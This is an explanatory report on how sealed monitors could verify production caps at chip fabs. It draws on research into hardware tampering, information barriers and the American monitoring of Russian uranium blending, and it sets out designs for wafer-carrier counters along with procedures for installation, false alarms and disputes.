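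Designers assemble digital chips from standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logical operation. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues published electron-microscope images of four chips, taken from the back, along with design files that differed from each chip in six cells, and tested whether their software could find the differences. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a method that locates the vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and averages 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. It then checks whether another cell type fits the dots better than the one named in the design file.

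| Manufacturing process | Altered cells found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Altered cells found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method missed half of the altered cells on the most advanced chip. The 2026 method missed none, but it mistook bright spots in the 65 nm images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, although their counts show a reduction on only two. A person has to look at each false alarm. At a minute each, 91 false alarms would take an hour and a half to check, and 5,000 would take two working weeks.

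None of the six-cell tests included the hardest case, a pair of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. Dorschel and colleagues found five such pairs in the 28 nm library, one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries, and some nearly identical pairs in the 65 nm library. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Sharper images of the same kind would not help, because the difference isn't in the vias. In a design study that stopped short of manufacturing, the team disabled a processor's security check by swapping only two or three such cells.

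The remedy adds little area or power if designers apply it early. Dorschel and colleagues laid out the 28 nm chip again without the nine cell types in the five pairs, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The foundry's library would still contain those cells, but nothing in the design would resemble them, so a substitute would be easy to spot.

Another gap is that a foundry can change the impurities in the silicon, which alters how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. Some microscope techniques can show this, but Dorschel and colleagues expect applying them to a whole chip to be costly. They also expect look-alike cells to be more common in processes finer than 28 nm, although they tested only one library at 28 nm. A wafer counter doesn't need a process that fine.

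Getting the design file may be a bigger obstacle, because makers of commercial controllers seldom publish their layouts. Without it, the parties could compare a chip only with another copy, whose origin they would also have to trust. Imaging therefore works best for a chip with an open or jointly developed design.

These results qualify a claim by Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), who built a warhead instrument without digital chips. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, they cite a 2015 review and write that proving there is no undeclared logic among millions of transistors at a scale of about 50 nanometres "is not achievable with current inspection techniques". Since that review, researchers have compared every cell in whole chips with the design at 40 and 28 nanometres and, with the newer method, found every planted change. But the claim still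 holds for the chip inside a working instrument, which inspectors cannot photograph without destroying it, and for changes that do not appear in the images.

### Processors from the 1970s

Inspectors could also use a chip simple enough to understand completely. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, list the processors in earlier information barriers. The Los Alamos demonstration used Intel 386 and 486 chips, and TRIS used a later chip from the same family. Their own group's instrument, built in 2015, had an 866-megahertz processor running Linux. They write that the developers of most such projects praised simplicity but failed to achieve it.

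Their alternative uses the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple II and early game consoles. It has 4,237 transistors, made in an 8-micron process. An optical microscope can show features of that size, and enthusiasts have used photographs to reconstruct the whole circuit and build a working replica from separate transistors.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting such a chip. It has too little computing power to hide much, and nobody who made chips forty years ago could have planted a weakness aimed at a treaty instrument that did not exist yet. The second reason applies only to chips that are provably old. A company still makes the 6502 today, and a host with a fab could make new ones and put an old date on the package. Inspectors would have to open a sample to check their age, and the monitoring party might prefer to supply the chips from its own stock of old computers.

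They tested the idea with an Apple IIe and two plug-in cards, one to power a radiation detector and one to digitise its signals. As in TRIS, the program sorts the gamma rays into a few broad energy groups, in this case twelve, and compares the result with a template. They chose to count 262,144 gamma rays, which takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 a second. The spectra matched those from a modern detector system almost exactly, and the instrument could detect subtle differences between radiation sources. The test objects were small laboratory sources, not warhead components.

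Besides the processor, inspectors would have to check the commercial power-supply module on one card and the converter chip on the other. One advantage of the 6502 is that its program is stored outside the processor, on a floppy disk or in a separate memory chip. Inspectors could remove the memory chip and read it on their own equipment. In many modern controllers the program is stored inside the chip, so inspectors have to rely on the chip itself to output it accurately.

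A 6502 could easily run the carrier counter, which adds at most 25 to a total about once an hour. It could also apply the rule that a carrier counts as full when the light beam and the scale disagree. It would struggle to run a camera that measures dies.

### Counting without a processor

Kowitt and colleagues' analogue barrier, mentioned in the first section, has no processor or program. It has about 500 separate components, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, most of them large enough to handle. At a minute each, one person could check them all in a working day. Only 15 of them receive the detector's raw signal, so the host can concentrate on those when looking for leaks.

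The instrument fires pulses of neutrons through an object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so the arrival time gives the energy. A capacitor charges at a steady rate after each pulse, so its voltage acts as a clock. The circuit lets the detector's signal through only while the voltage is between two preset levels, and otherwise shorts it to ground. A chain of flip-flops counts the neutrons detected in that window and shows the total in binary on a row of lights.

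The circuit counted neutrons in two time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where neither of the main uranium isotopes does. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 ± 0.008 for a foil of highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six times the combined uncertainty. An ordinary digital recorder gave ratios of 0.362 and 0.489, which suggests that the circuit worked properly.

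The neutron source was less steady than the circuit, with output that varied by more than 15% in a single day, and the published result uses only the two days without that problem. The team tested extremes of enrichment, not an imitation designed to fool the instrument, and did not measure how far the settings drift over time. They acknowledge that someone could tamper with a component at the factory or during shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the high-voltage supply.

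A digital instrument can be reprogrammed to measure something new, but this one needs physical changes to its components. In a wafer counter, that inflexibility could protect the host, because nobody can secretly change a threshold set by the wiring.

The following design for the carrier counter is inferred from that circuit. As a light beam moves down the carrier, a sensor sends one pulse for each wafer, and fifteen flip-flops count the pulses. At the start of each month, the wiring resets them to 12,267 instead of zero. The 20,501st wafer brings the total to 32,768, one more than the flip-flops can hold, so the counter overflows and stores a "yes" for the monthly light. Inspectors can work out the cap of 20,500 from the board by checking which eleven of the fifteen flip-flops reset to one.

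This counter would probably need fewer parts than the neutron instrument, but it could not read wafer codes, and the rule for doubtful carriers would need a lot of extra circuitry. A host with a fab could also hide a small chip inside what looks like a single transistor, although an X-ray or sawing open a sample should reveal it.

### Hardware from one side, firmware from the other

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that keeps the processor but divides responsibility for it. The design builds on the red and black computers in TRIS. The host supplies the hardware for the red computer, which handles the secret data, and the inspectors supply its firmware. Each side also brings its own black computer, so neither has to read the result from the other's display.

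The host supplies the board and the inspectors supply the firmware, so the host knows the board contains no hidden transmitter and the inspectors know which calculation they asked for. Brotz and colleagues at Sandia present this as an untested design concept. Two risks seem to remain. The inspectors' firmware could hide data in the permitted result, so the host would want to read every line of it and keep the independent clock that controls when the light can change. The host's processor might also not execute the firmware faithfully.

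Requiring the host to hand over its boards before it sees the firmware could reduce the second risk, because the host would have to guess what program an altered processor will need to defeat. Kütt and Glaser make a similar argument about old chips, though they rely on a gap of decades rather than weeks. The monitoring party could also rewrite the firmware between inspections so that it computes the same result in a different way, although the host would have to certify each version.

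### Replaying random inputs

The firmware check in the Trusted Processor calculates a code from the stored program. Vavrek and colleagues show that this kind of check can miss changes to other software the program relies on. They altered a general software library used by the measurement program but left the program itself untouched, so a code calculated from the program's text would still have matched.

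Their test treats the instrument as a whole. Before handing it over, the inspectors run it many times with randomly chosen settings and record the results. When it comes back, they repeat the same settings in the same order and compare. The host must not know the sequence. Radioactive sources never give exactly the same reading twice, so the comparison allows for chance:

χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (before − after)² / (before + after)

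The sum covers the detector's 1,024 energy channels. As in TRIS, a result close to 1 means a match.

They made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each with a gamma-ray detector. In one trial, the altered software added 10% to the counts during a single hour of the day. The settings that the inspectors randomized included the computer's clock, which they varied over three hours, and 38 of the 100 repeats exceeded the alarm threshold of 2. Without tampering, none did. In another trial, the software shifted the total count towards an expected value. The threshold had to be 4 in this trial, probably because the detector's readings drifted with the surroundings. Seventy repeats exceeded it. One measurement without tampering also did, apparently because the detector had just started up.

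Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that the test finds tampering only if its trigger is within the range of inputs tested. Software triggered only by plutonium would not react to the caesium source they used. They also doubt that the method is much use for information barriers, because these release only a few bits and accept few settings.

A wafer counter should suit the method better, because its test display shows a number and an unaltered counter gives exactly the same number each time. Inspectors could vary the number and position of the wafers, the time between carriers, the temperature and the supply voltage. They could also run the same sequence on a reference copy in their own laboratory. But a carrier has 25 slots, which allows 33.5 million combinations of full and empty slots. If a hidden program reacted to only one of them, testing 300 random carriers would have about a 1 in 110,000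 chance of finding it. A rule that every carrier must leave full, except perhaps one a day, would make it much harder to trigger the program this way.

### Measuring without recording the secret

All these methods protect or check electronics that handle a secret. A physical zero-knowledge measurement is designed so that the electronics never receive the secret. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

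*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) uses detectors with no electronics. Each is a tube of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles. Suppose that 1,000 bubbles would form in a tube with nothing in the way, and that the genuine object lets through enough neutrons for 400. The host privately exposes the tube in advance until it contains 600. If the inspected object is identical to the genuine one, every tube ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, and the inspectors learn nothing about the object. If it is a fake, some tubes end up with noticeably more or fewer.

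The host could prepare the tubes to match a fake, so the inspectors decide at random which tubes go with which object, including one reference object that they already trust. Suppose the host presents nine fakes alongside the reference, and prepares nine sets of tubes to match the fakes and one to match the reference. It is certain to escape detection only if the inspectors give the reference its matching set, a chance of one in ten. If a mismatch goes unnoticed 10% of the time, the total chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 19%, and repeating the test lowers it.

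The experiment used aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, seven detector positions, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. It confirmed the matching arrangement and could distinguish arrangements that differed significantly. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) object that fast neutrons do not separate isotopes well enough to catch every fake.

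They put a filter in the beam instead. The host makes the filter and keeps its composition secret, and the inspectors measure the genuine object and the candidate through it. The detector records a spectrum, but inspectors cannot tell how much of it comes from the filter. In five-minute measurements with molybdenum and tungsten as stand-ins for plutonium isotopes, the method rejected objects with the wrong mixture. A box-shaped imitation of a cylinder looked identical from the front but failed when they turned it. The host has to supply a new filter for each angle, because several measurements through one filter could let inspectors work out what is behind it. Kowitt and colleagues used a similar filter, a layer of uranium of undisclosed thickness, as a second protection alongside their circuit.

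A fab could use the same principle to hide its yield. Dies of the size in the example weigh about 1.4 grams each, so the 64 from one wafer weigh about 92 grams, however many of them work. If the host weighed the good and rejected dies together in one closed box, the scale would show whether any were missing, and no instrument would record the yield. The host could still replace good dies with blanks unless something also checked the pattern. The method is also of little use for a carrier counter, where the secret is a total that builds up over a month rather than a property of one object.

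### The options for a wafer-carrier counter

The table applies each approach to the carrier counter. Its entries are inferences from the experiments above, none of which involved a fab.

| Approach | What the host must trust | What the monitoring party must trust | What inspectors can check after installation | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern controller, with sample copies photographed | That the firmware hides nothing in the lights | That the chip in use matches the samples | Counts on test carriers | Show that the chip in use is unaltered |
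| 1970s processor | The same, for a program short enough to read in full | That the processor is genuinely old | Counts, and the program in its separate memory chip | Analyse camera images quickly |
| Pulse counter made of separate parts | The wiring and a few hundred parts | That no part hides a chip | Counts, and each part by eye and with a meter | Read wafer codes, or change the cap without rewiring |
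| Host's hardware, monitoring party's firmware | That the firmware hides nothing in the result | That the hardware runs the firmware faithfully | The result on their own display | Reveal an altered processor |
| Replayed random inputs, added to any of the above | That the test reveals only dummy data | That any trigger lies within the range tested | The whole chain from sensor to display | Find a trigger that the test never reaches |
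| Physical zero-knowledge comparison | Its own preparation of the measurement | That the reference object is genuine | The detectors, by exposing them again | Keep a running total |

For this counter, the separate parts combined with random test carriers seem the strongest choice, since it only has to count pulses. The balance check that compares wafers with good and rejected dies involves multiplication and several sensors, which favours an old processor. A camera that measures dies probably needs a modern chip. In that case the parties would do best to design the chip openly, leave out the look-alike cells and have it made in an older process outside the host's country.

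### What open AI-chip security devices add

Proposals to put monitoring devices on the AI chips themselves face the same problem. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can verify claims about how the chip is used. They want the devices to be "fully open source and auditable" so that every party can trust them, and robust against tampering by states.

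An open design lets each side look for weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the device in front of an inspector follows the design. Petrie and colleagues therefore also require the parties to secure and monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and processors to everyone's satisfaction. A fab monitor needs the same safeguard. The enclosure erases the device's secret keys if someone breaks into it, much as the carrier counter erases its total.

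Their devices also face demands that a fab monitor can avoid. Each must keep up with an AI chip, and every accelerator or small group of accelerators would need one. Petrie and colleagues suggest the devices might need new firmware every three months, and each update would need a fresh audit. A carrier counter handles about one carrier an hour, a plant might need only a few counters, and the counter's program might never change, so the parties can use large, slow parts and inspect them by hand. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their device is feasible, but they say several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

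Even when these devices are ready, fab monitors cannot simply adopt them. The processors inside would come from a fab, possibly one the agreement covers, so the parties would need an independent way to check that fab's work before relying on it.

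## Installing and running monitors in a working fab

An instrument that both sides accept in the laboratory still has to be installed in the host's plant, run on the host's electricity and stay there for years among the host's staff. The longest comparable experience was in Russia, where American instruments monitored the dilution of weapons uranium in working plants from 1999 until the programme ended in 2013.

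### American monitors in Russian uranium plants

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013). Russian plants blended gas that was about 90% uranium-235 with gas at 1.5% to make a product of about 4%. The Americans wanted evidence that the fuel came from weapons uranium, since Russia could also have made it by ordinary enrichment.

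Oak Ridge and Los Alamos built a monitor that fits around the three pipes at the blending point. It measures enrichment much as the Capenhurst monitor did. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) explains how it measures flow. Californium sources around the pipe send neutrons into the gas, and a shutter opens and closes every ten seconds to let them through or block them. The neutrons split some uranium-235 atoms, and the fragments drift downstream past a detector. The delay gives the speed of the gas, and the strength of the signal gives the amount of uranium-235.

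On the weapons-grade pipe, the shutter repeatedly opened for ten minutes and then closed for ten. If the detector on the product pipe picked up the same 20-minute cycle, the weapons-grade uranium had gone into the fuel. The measurement of uranium-235 flow was uncertain by about 25%, which was accurate enough to show that blending was happening but too imprecise to enforce a cap on production. The buyers could also weigh the fuel when it arrived, whereas a party monitoring a fab receives no delivery to check.

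The equipment took much less time to install than to approve. *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities* (Mastal, Powell and colleagues, 2000) gives the sequence for the first plant, at Novouralsk in the Urals.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | The governments agree to install the monitor. It must meet all Russian regulations, and the United States pays for certification |
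| June 1997 | Russia's nuclear regulator issues a new rule for foreign equipment, which requires a safety review and an independent second review |
| May 1998 | The atomic energy ministry and the plant approve a list of safety and operating requirements |
| November 1998 | They approve an evaluation of the monitor against that list. A second institute reviews both documents, and the regulator gives final approval |
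| 11 January 1999 | Installation begins |
| 2 February 1999 | A committee of Russian and American experts signs the letter of acceptance |

The committee inspected the monitor before anyone put in the radioactive sources. After calibration, it checked the plant's operating data to confirm that the monitor had not disturbed production. The Americans had already installed a copy at their uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and Russia accepted the American safety approval in place of its usual acceptance tests.

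Safety was only part of the reason for the delay. *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also mentions Russian concerns about how the United States would use the data. During start-up, the monitor measured enrichment accurately but needed adjustment to measure the amount of product. The two governments had not yet agreed how the Americans would take the data away, or what would happen if the monitor's readings differed from the plant's records. Oak Ridge counts the monitor as operational from February 1999, but GAO wrote in September of that year that it was not yet in routine use.

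Oak Ridge tested the equipment for the second plant, at Zelenogorsk, for more than a month and shipped it in 32 crates in December 2001. Both sides took an inventory in February 2002, and the Russian ministry then completed a 30-day security inspection. The monitor started up a year later. Uckan and colleagues list background measurements, calibration and a check that the system worked, but these would not necessarily reveal a well-hidden alteration made during the inspection. A third monitor followed at Seversk in October 2004. Benton, Decman and Leich (2005) report in *Transparency* that instruments covered all the blending from then on, eight years after Russia had agreed to the idea.

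### What the visitors saw, and what went wrong

American access differed between plants. At Novouralsk, two to four Americans staffed a permanent office and could visit the blending area every day. They could put seals on containers and some equipment, and get copies of the plant's records. At the other plants, teams could visit up to six times a year for five days, with 30 working days' notice. They could see sealed containers of weapon parts and the metal shavings cut from them. The shapes of the parts were secret, so in 1999 the Americans were still negotiating to watch the cutting. They suggested covering the parts with a shroud.

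*Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, 1999) describes portable instruments that stayed at the Russian plants under seal and came out only when the American visitors asked for them. Russian technicians operated the instruments while the Americans watched. Ordinary accounting forms went to Moscow for a classification review and reached the Americans within two months. The Americans could read forms containing commercial secrets only at the plant, where they copied the relevant figures by hand. A fab might accept hand-copying for a few figures because it limits how much a visitor can take away.

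Nobody seems to have published a log of the monitoring instruments' outages, so their reliability is hard to judge. The developers did at least plan for repairs. Lawrence Livermore reports that they chose simple, modular equipment because it had to run continuously and Americans would have very little access to it. The known interruptions were in staffing. Radev (2011) notes in *2010 Annual Health Physics Report for the HEU Transparency Program* that no American monitoring staff were at Novouralsk in July and August 2010.

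The californium sources also needed replacing about every two years, when decay had cut their output to roughly 60%. In 2010 Russian specialists changed them at all three plants while both sides watched by remote video, which reduced everyone's radiation dose. They measured the new sources against the old ones, which helped rule out the sources as a cause of odd flow readings. The new sources were strong enough to last until the end of the programme. A fab monitor should have batteries and lamps that outlast the planned interval between visits, since every replacement gives someone a reason to open the monitor.

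### Who already gets into a fab

Chip plants are secretive, but outsiders regularly enter them. These outsiders' contracts are seldom public, so the second column of this table gives usual industry practice and the other two columns are inferences.

| Visitor | What the visitor does | Access this suggests a fab could tolerate | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker's service engineer | Opens and repairs the company's own machines, and reads their sensor data | Outsiders beside the line every day, with their own test equipment | The fab cannot run without these engineers |
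| Customer's auditor | Checks procedures and quality records for the customer's own products | Escorted visits and sampling of records | The auditor sees little about other customers |
| Security evaluator for smart-card chips | Checks who can enter, how the plant accounts for wafers and how it destroys rejects | Outside checks on scrap | The plant wants the certificate to win business |
| US export-control official | Checks that a plant uses American tools as its licence allows | Occasional visits by a foreign government | The plant needs American tools, and Chinese officials have to agree to the visit |

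A sealed counter beside a shipping station would be less intrusive than a service engineer opening up a lithography machine. But the engineer works for a supplier that would lose the fab's business if it leaked secrets. A monitoring government could pass secrets to its own chip companies, and the fab could not respond by cancelling a contract.

The American arrangement for foreign-owned fabs in China relies more on leverage than on inspection. Until the end of 2025, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could bring American tools into their Chinese plants under a standing exemption that required them to admit US officials for on-site reviews. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that annual licences replaced the exemption for 2026. TSMC's licence covers its Nanjing plant and spares its suppliers from applying individually, according to a company statement in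 a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Neither account mentions inspections. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington was holding back approval for American equipment that SK Hynix needs at its Dalian plant.

The companies have kept these plants running under a foreign regulator that can stop their tool supply, so they can operate under strict conditions. But nobody has asked them to leave a sealed foreign instrument running on the production line.

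### From delivery to disposal

The table covers the working life of a wafer-carrier counter, assuming the parties have already chosen a copy by the random draw described earlier. Its entries are inferences from the nuclear cases.

| Stage | Who has custody | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of parts and copies | A shipper, with seals from both sides on the crates | A broken seal, or a difference from the joint inventory |
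| Host certification | The host alone | Nothing at the time; later, an altered copy among those taken apart |
| Cleanroom and safety approval | The host, using a spare copy | The spare differs from the reference copies |
| Draw, sealing and start-up | Both sides in the same room | A seal that does not match the photographs, or a wrong count of dummy wafers |
| Normal running | The host's building, with seals and a camera | A red health light, a gap in the numbered messages, or someone at the case on camera |
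| Routine check | Both sides | A changed weld scan or seal, or a wrong count |
| Repair | Both sides; old parts go into a joint store | A part that does not match the agreed design |
| Disposal | Both sides, until they have taken the counter apart | An alteration found inside |

**Safety approval.** The fab would check a monitor against its cleanroom rules. Tool suppliers routinely pay independent laboratories to test their tools against a SEMI safety guideline, and a monitor could go through the same process. The host would test a spare from the same batch, so approval could take months without anybody handling the monitor chosen for installation.

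**Seals and cameras.** Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with a state's resources could defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected. A monitor therefore needs several kinds of protection that take different skills to beat, such as a welded case, switches inside it and a fibre-optic loop that stops carrying light if cut. A camera could also watch the case, with a metal hood limiting its view so that it doesn't record every passing carrier and reveal the pace of production. The camera could store its pictures encrypted inside the plant, with each side holding half of the key, and overwrite them after 90 days. The parties would look at the pictures only after an alarm.

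**Signing and sending the answer.** The simple pulse counter has no processor, so a separate sealed box outside the barrier would read its light. Once a month the box would write a short message with the counter's number, the month and the answer, and sign it with a secret key. Both sides could check the signature, and a missing number would show that a message had disappeared. The host should see the message before it leaves and be the one to pass it on.

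The signature can leak information as well. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for one message, so a malicious program could hide data in which one it picks. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia called this a subliminal channel in 1983. A method that allows only one valid signature per message prevents this. The signing box also never receives the production total, so it would have little to leak besides the yes-or-no result.

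**Repair and disposal.** Repairs should consist of replacing whole sealed units, because neither side can be sure what the other did to a unit it opened. Both sides would keep spares in a store that opens only with a key from each. Disposal is the monitoring party's one chance to take apart the counter used in the fab. Both sides would cut its power and then compare every part with their reference copies. If the host had altered a counter that was not picked for inspection in the random draw, this comparison could still expose the tampering, although perhaps years too late. Vavrek and colleagues similarly argue that the host must return instruments immediately after a measurement, before it has time to undo any tampering.

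### The quarrel over authentication in 2010–2011

The United States and Britain rehearsed much of this for warheads in an exercise that ran from July 2010 to December 2011. One team played the country whose weapons were to be dismantled, and the other played the inspectors. The exercise was the last and most extensive of four in managed access. NNSA writes that it drew on a decade of joint measurements and workshops on seals and authentication. A 2011 photograph shows an American monitor inspecting an item with polarised light.

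The teams disagreed about who could take part in authentication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes a 2016 review by Danielle Hauck and Iain Russell. The monitoring team didn't expect to have to justify its tests, or its decisions about which equipment to trust. The host team expected "an equal stake in authentication activities", partly because a badly run test could lead to a false finding that it had broken the treaty. The monitoring team found the host team's questions intrusive and controlling. When it refused to answer them, the host team began to doubt that it was sincere about cooperating.

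Both positions are reasonable. If the host knows which tests are coming and why, it can design an alteration that passes them. But a host that has no part in the tests cannot defend itself against a mistake, or against an inspector who wants an excuse to see more. The tension would probably be much worse between the United States and China.

One compromise would be to let the monitoring party test the copies it took home however it liked, without giving reasons. Before using a result against the host, it would have to repeat the test in front of the host's engineers, on the suspect unit and both reference copies. The host would then learn about that test only after it had produced a suspicious result.

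The parties should settle such questions before the first visit to the fab. In an earlier exercise, at Britain's Burghfield weapons plant in 2002, negotiations over access put considerable pressure on the host's team leader, and minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust. The teams reached compromises only after talking for some time.

### One false alarm a month

Suppose an agreement covers 100 sealed monitors in ten plants, and each has a 1% chance of a false tamper alarm in any month. The average is 100 × 0.01, or one false alarm a month. The chance of at least one is:

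1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

So inspectors would deal with a false alarm in most months, and about twelve a year.

Almost none of the alarms would mean cheating. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that a host somewhere opens a monitor, and the seals catch it nine times out of ten. Genuine alarms would then average 0.018 a month, compared with one false alarm a month, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be genuine. Inspectors who accused the host after every alarm would usually be wrong, but if they got used to ignoring alarms, a host could open a monitor and blame a bad switch.

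Two tamper sensors of different kinds on each monitor would help. If each sensor has a 1% monthly false alarm rate and they fail independently, both would go off falsely in the same month on one of the 100 monitors about once in eight years. If each sensor catches nine in ten real break-ins, a break-in would trip both about 81% of the time. One alarm would lead to a routine check, and two to a formal inquiry.

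A cluster of alarms is also informative, because five or more false alarms in one month would occur only about once in 24 years if the monitors failed independently. But an earthquake or a dip in the mains voltage can disturb a whole building, so their failures may not be independent. Fabs record such events closely because they also spoil wafers, and a small sealed sensor beside the monitors could confirm the host's record.

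Counting alarms by plant needs more care. An honest plant with ten monitors would average 1.2 false alarms a year and have less than a 1% chance of five or more. Among ten such plants, the chance that at least one reaches five is about 7%. Vavrek and colleagues warn that more comparisons also make a false positive more likely in their own test.

### Separating a fault from cheating

After an alarm, neither side should open the instrument alone, because the host could remove the evidence and the monitoring party could read the production total or plant something. The following procedure is an inference and would need testing.

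1. The alarm reaches both sides at the same moment. Nobody touches the instrument, and a spare counter or inspectors counting by hand take over.
2. Both sides examine the outside together. They compare the seals with the original photographs, scan the welds and check the records of power, temperature and vibration.
3. They run dummy carriers through the counter and compare its answers with those of a reference copy.
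4. They install a sealed spare and lock the suspect counter in a box with one lock from each side.
5. Both sides cut the power inside the box, which erases the total. They then take the counter apart together and compare it with both reference copies.
6. They record the alarm as an explained fault, an unexplained alarm or tampering.

When the host explains a fault, engineers should be able to reproduce the cause. If the host blames a voltage dip, the same dip should cause the same fault in a reference copy. Both sides already trust that hardware, so they can test the explanation without the host opening its production records.

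A drawback of erasing the total in step 5 is that it would also erase any hidden program that existed only in working memory. The design with separate parts mostly avoids this problem because it has no program, so any alteration would have to be physical.

Many alarms will probably remain unexplained, and the agreement should set a modest consequence for them. For example, inspectors could open 25% of the plant's carriers instead of 10% for the next three months. An honest host could tolerate this, while a host that was diverting carriers would be much more likely to be caught.

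The uranium programme is a precedent for settling a dispute without a verdict. In 1997 American monitors found that one cylinder of fuel did not meet the agreement's requirements, and the State Department refused to accept it. GAO reports that the American purchasing company bought the cylinder in February 1999 under a separate commercial contract. It did not count as weapons uranium, and purchases under the agreement continued. Parties to a chip agreement could similarly put disputed wafers in a joint store, or count them against the host's cap, while they argue about how the wafers left the building.

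### Stopped production and convenient safety rules

How much output a fab loses to a false alarm depends mainly on which operation stops. The example fab processes about 667 wafers a day. If each of the twelve false alarms a year halted lithography at one of the ten plants for two days, each plant would lose an average of 2.4 days a year, or about 1,600 wafers and 61,000 good dies. If the alarms held up only the shipping station, the fab would deliver the same wafers two days late. Monitors should therefore go where a halt would delay wafers rather than reduce output, unless only a tool inside the plant can provide the necessary count.

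Inspectors' time is a smaller burden. Benton and colleagues' figures for the Russian plants imply about 34 person-days a visit, so six visits a year take roughly 200 person-days per plant. The United States spent about $44 million on the whole programme over its first five years, according to GAO, whereas a leading-edge fab costs well over $10 billion.

Approval delays are a greater danger because the host controls them. In Russia the regulator issued its rule on foreign equipment six months after the governments had agreed to install the monitors. There is no evidence that it meant to obstruct them, and any regulator would want to review foreign radioactive sources in a uranium plant. But the United States had little leverage while it waited, because Russia had already received a $100 million advance for agreeing to the stronger measures. The Americans also chose to keep buying fuel, and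 about a third of what arrived from 1995 to 1998 came from plants where monitoring had not yet begun.

Safety limits leave room for judgement. When the plants replaced their californium sources in 2010, they applied a limit for rooms where people spend little time, which allowed six times the radiation dose rate at one metre. This permitted stronger sources and saved the Americans money. An obstructive host could have insisted on the stricter limit. Radev also recalls trouble getting a detailed safety report from Novouralsk, where the written terms did not mention one. The later terms for Zelenogorsk and Seversk included a right to the dose measurements on request.

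Inspectors should not have the power to overrule a fab's safety staff, who may be right about a gas leak or a fire risk. But the parties can give the host less reason to delay approval. They could name the safety standards and the testing laboratory in the agreement, and accept laboratory approvals from other countries, as Russia accepted the one from Paducah. If approval took longer than, say, 60 days, inspectors would start counting carriers by hand at the host's expense.

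US export officials already use a deadline of this kind. Under a policy the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in October 2022, a company can lose easy access to American goods if a foreign government blocks a check on it for 60 days. The Bureau doesn't have to prove that the government acted in bad faith. A chip agreement could work the same way, with the host receiving any payment or tool licence it wants from the deal only after the monitor passes its start-up tests.
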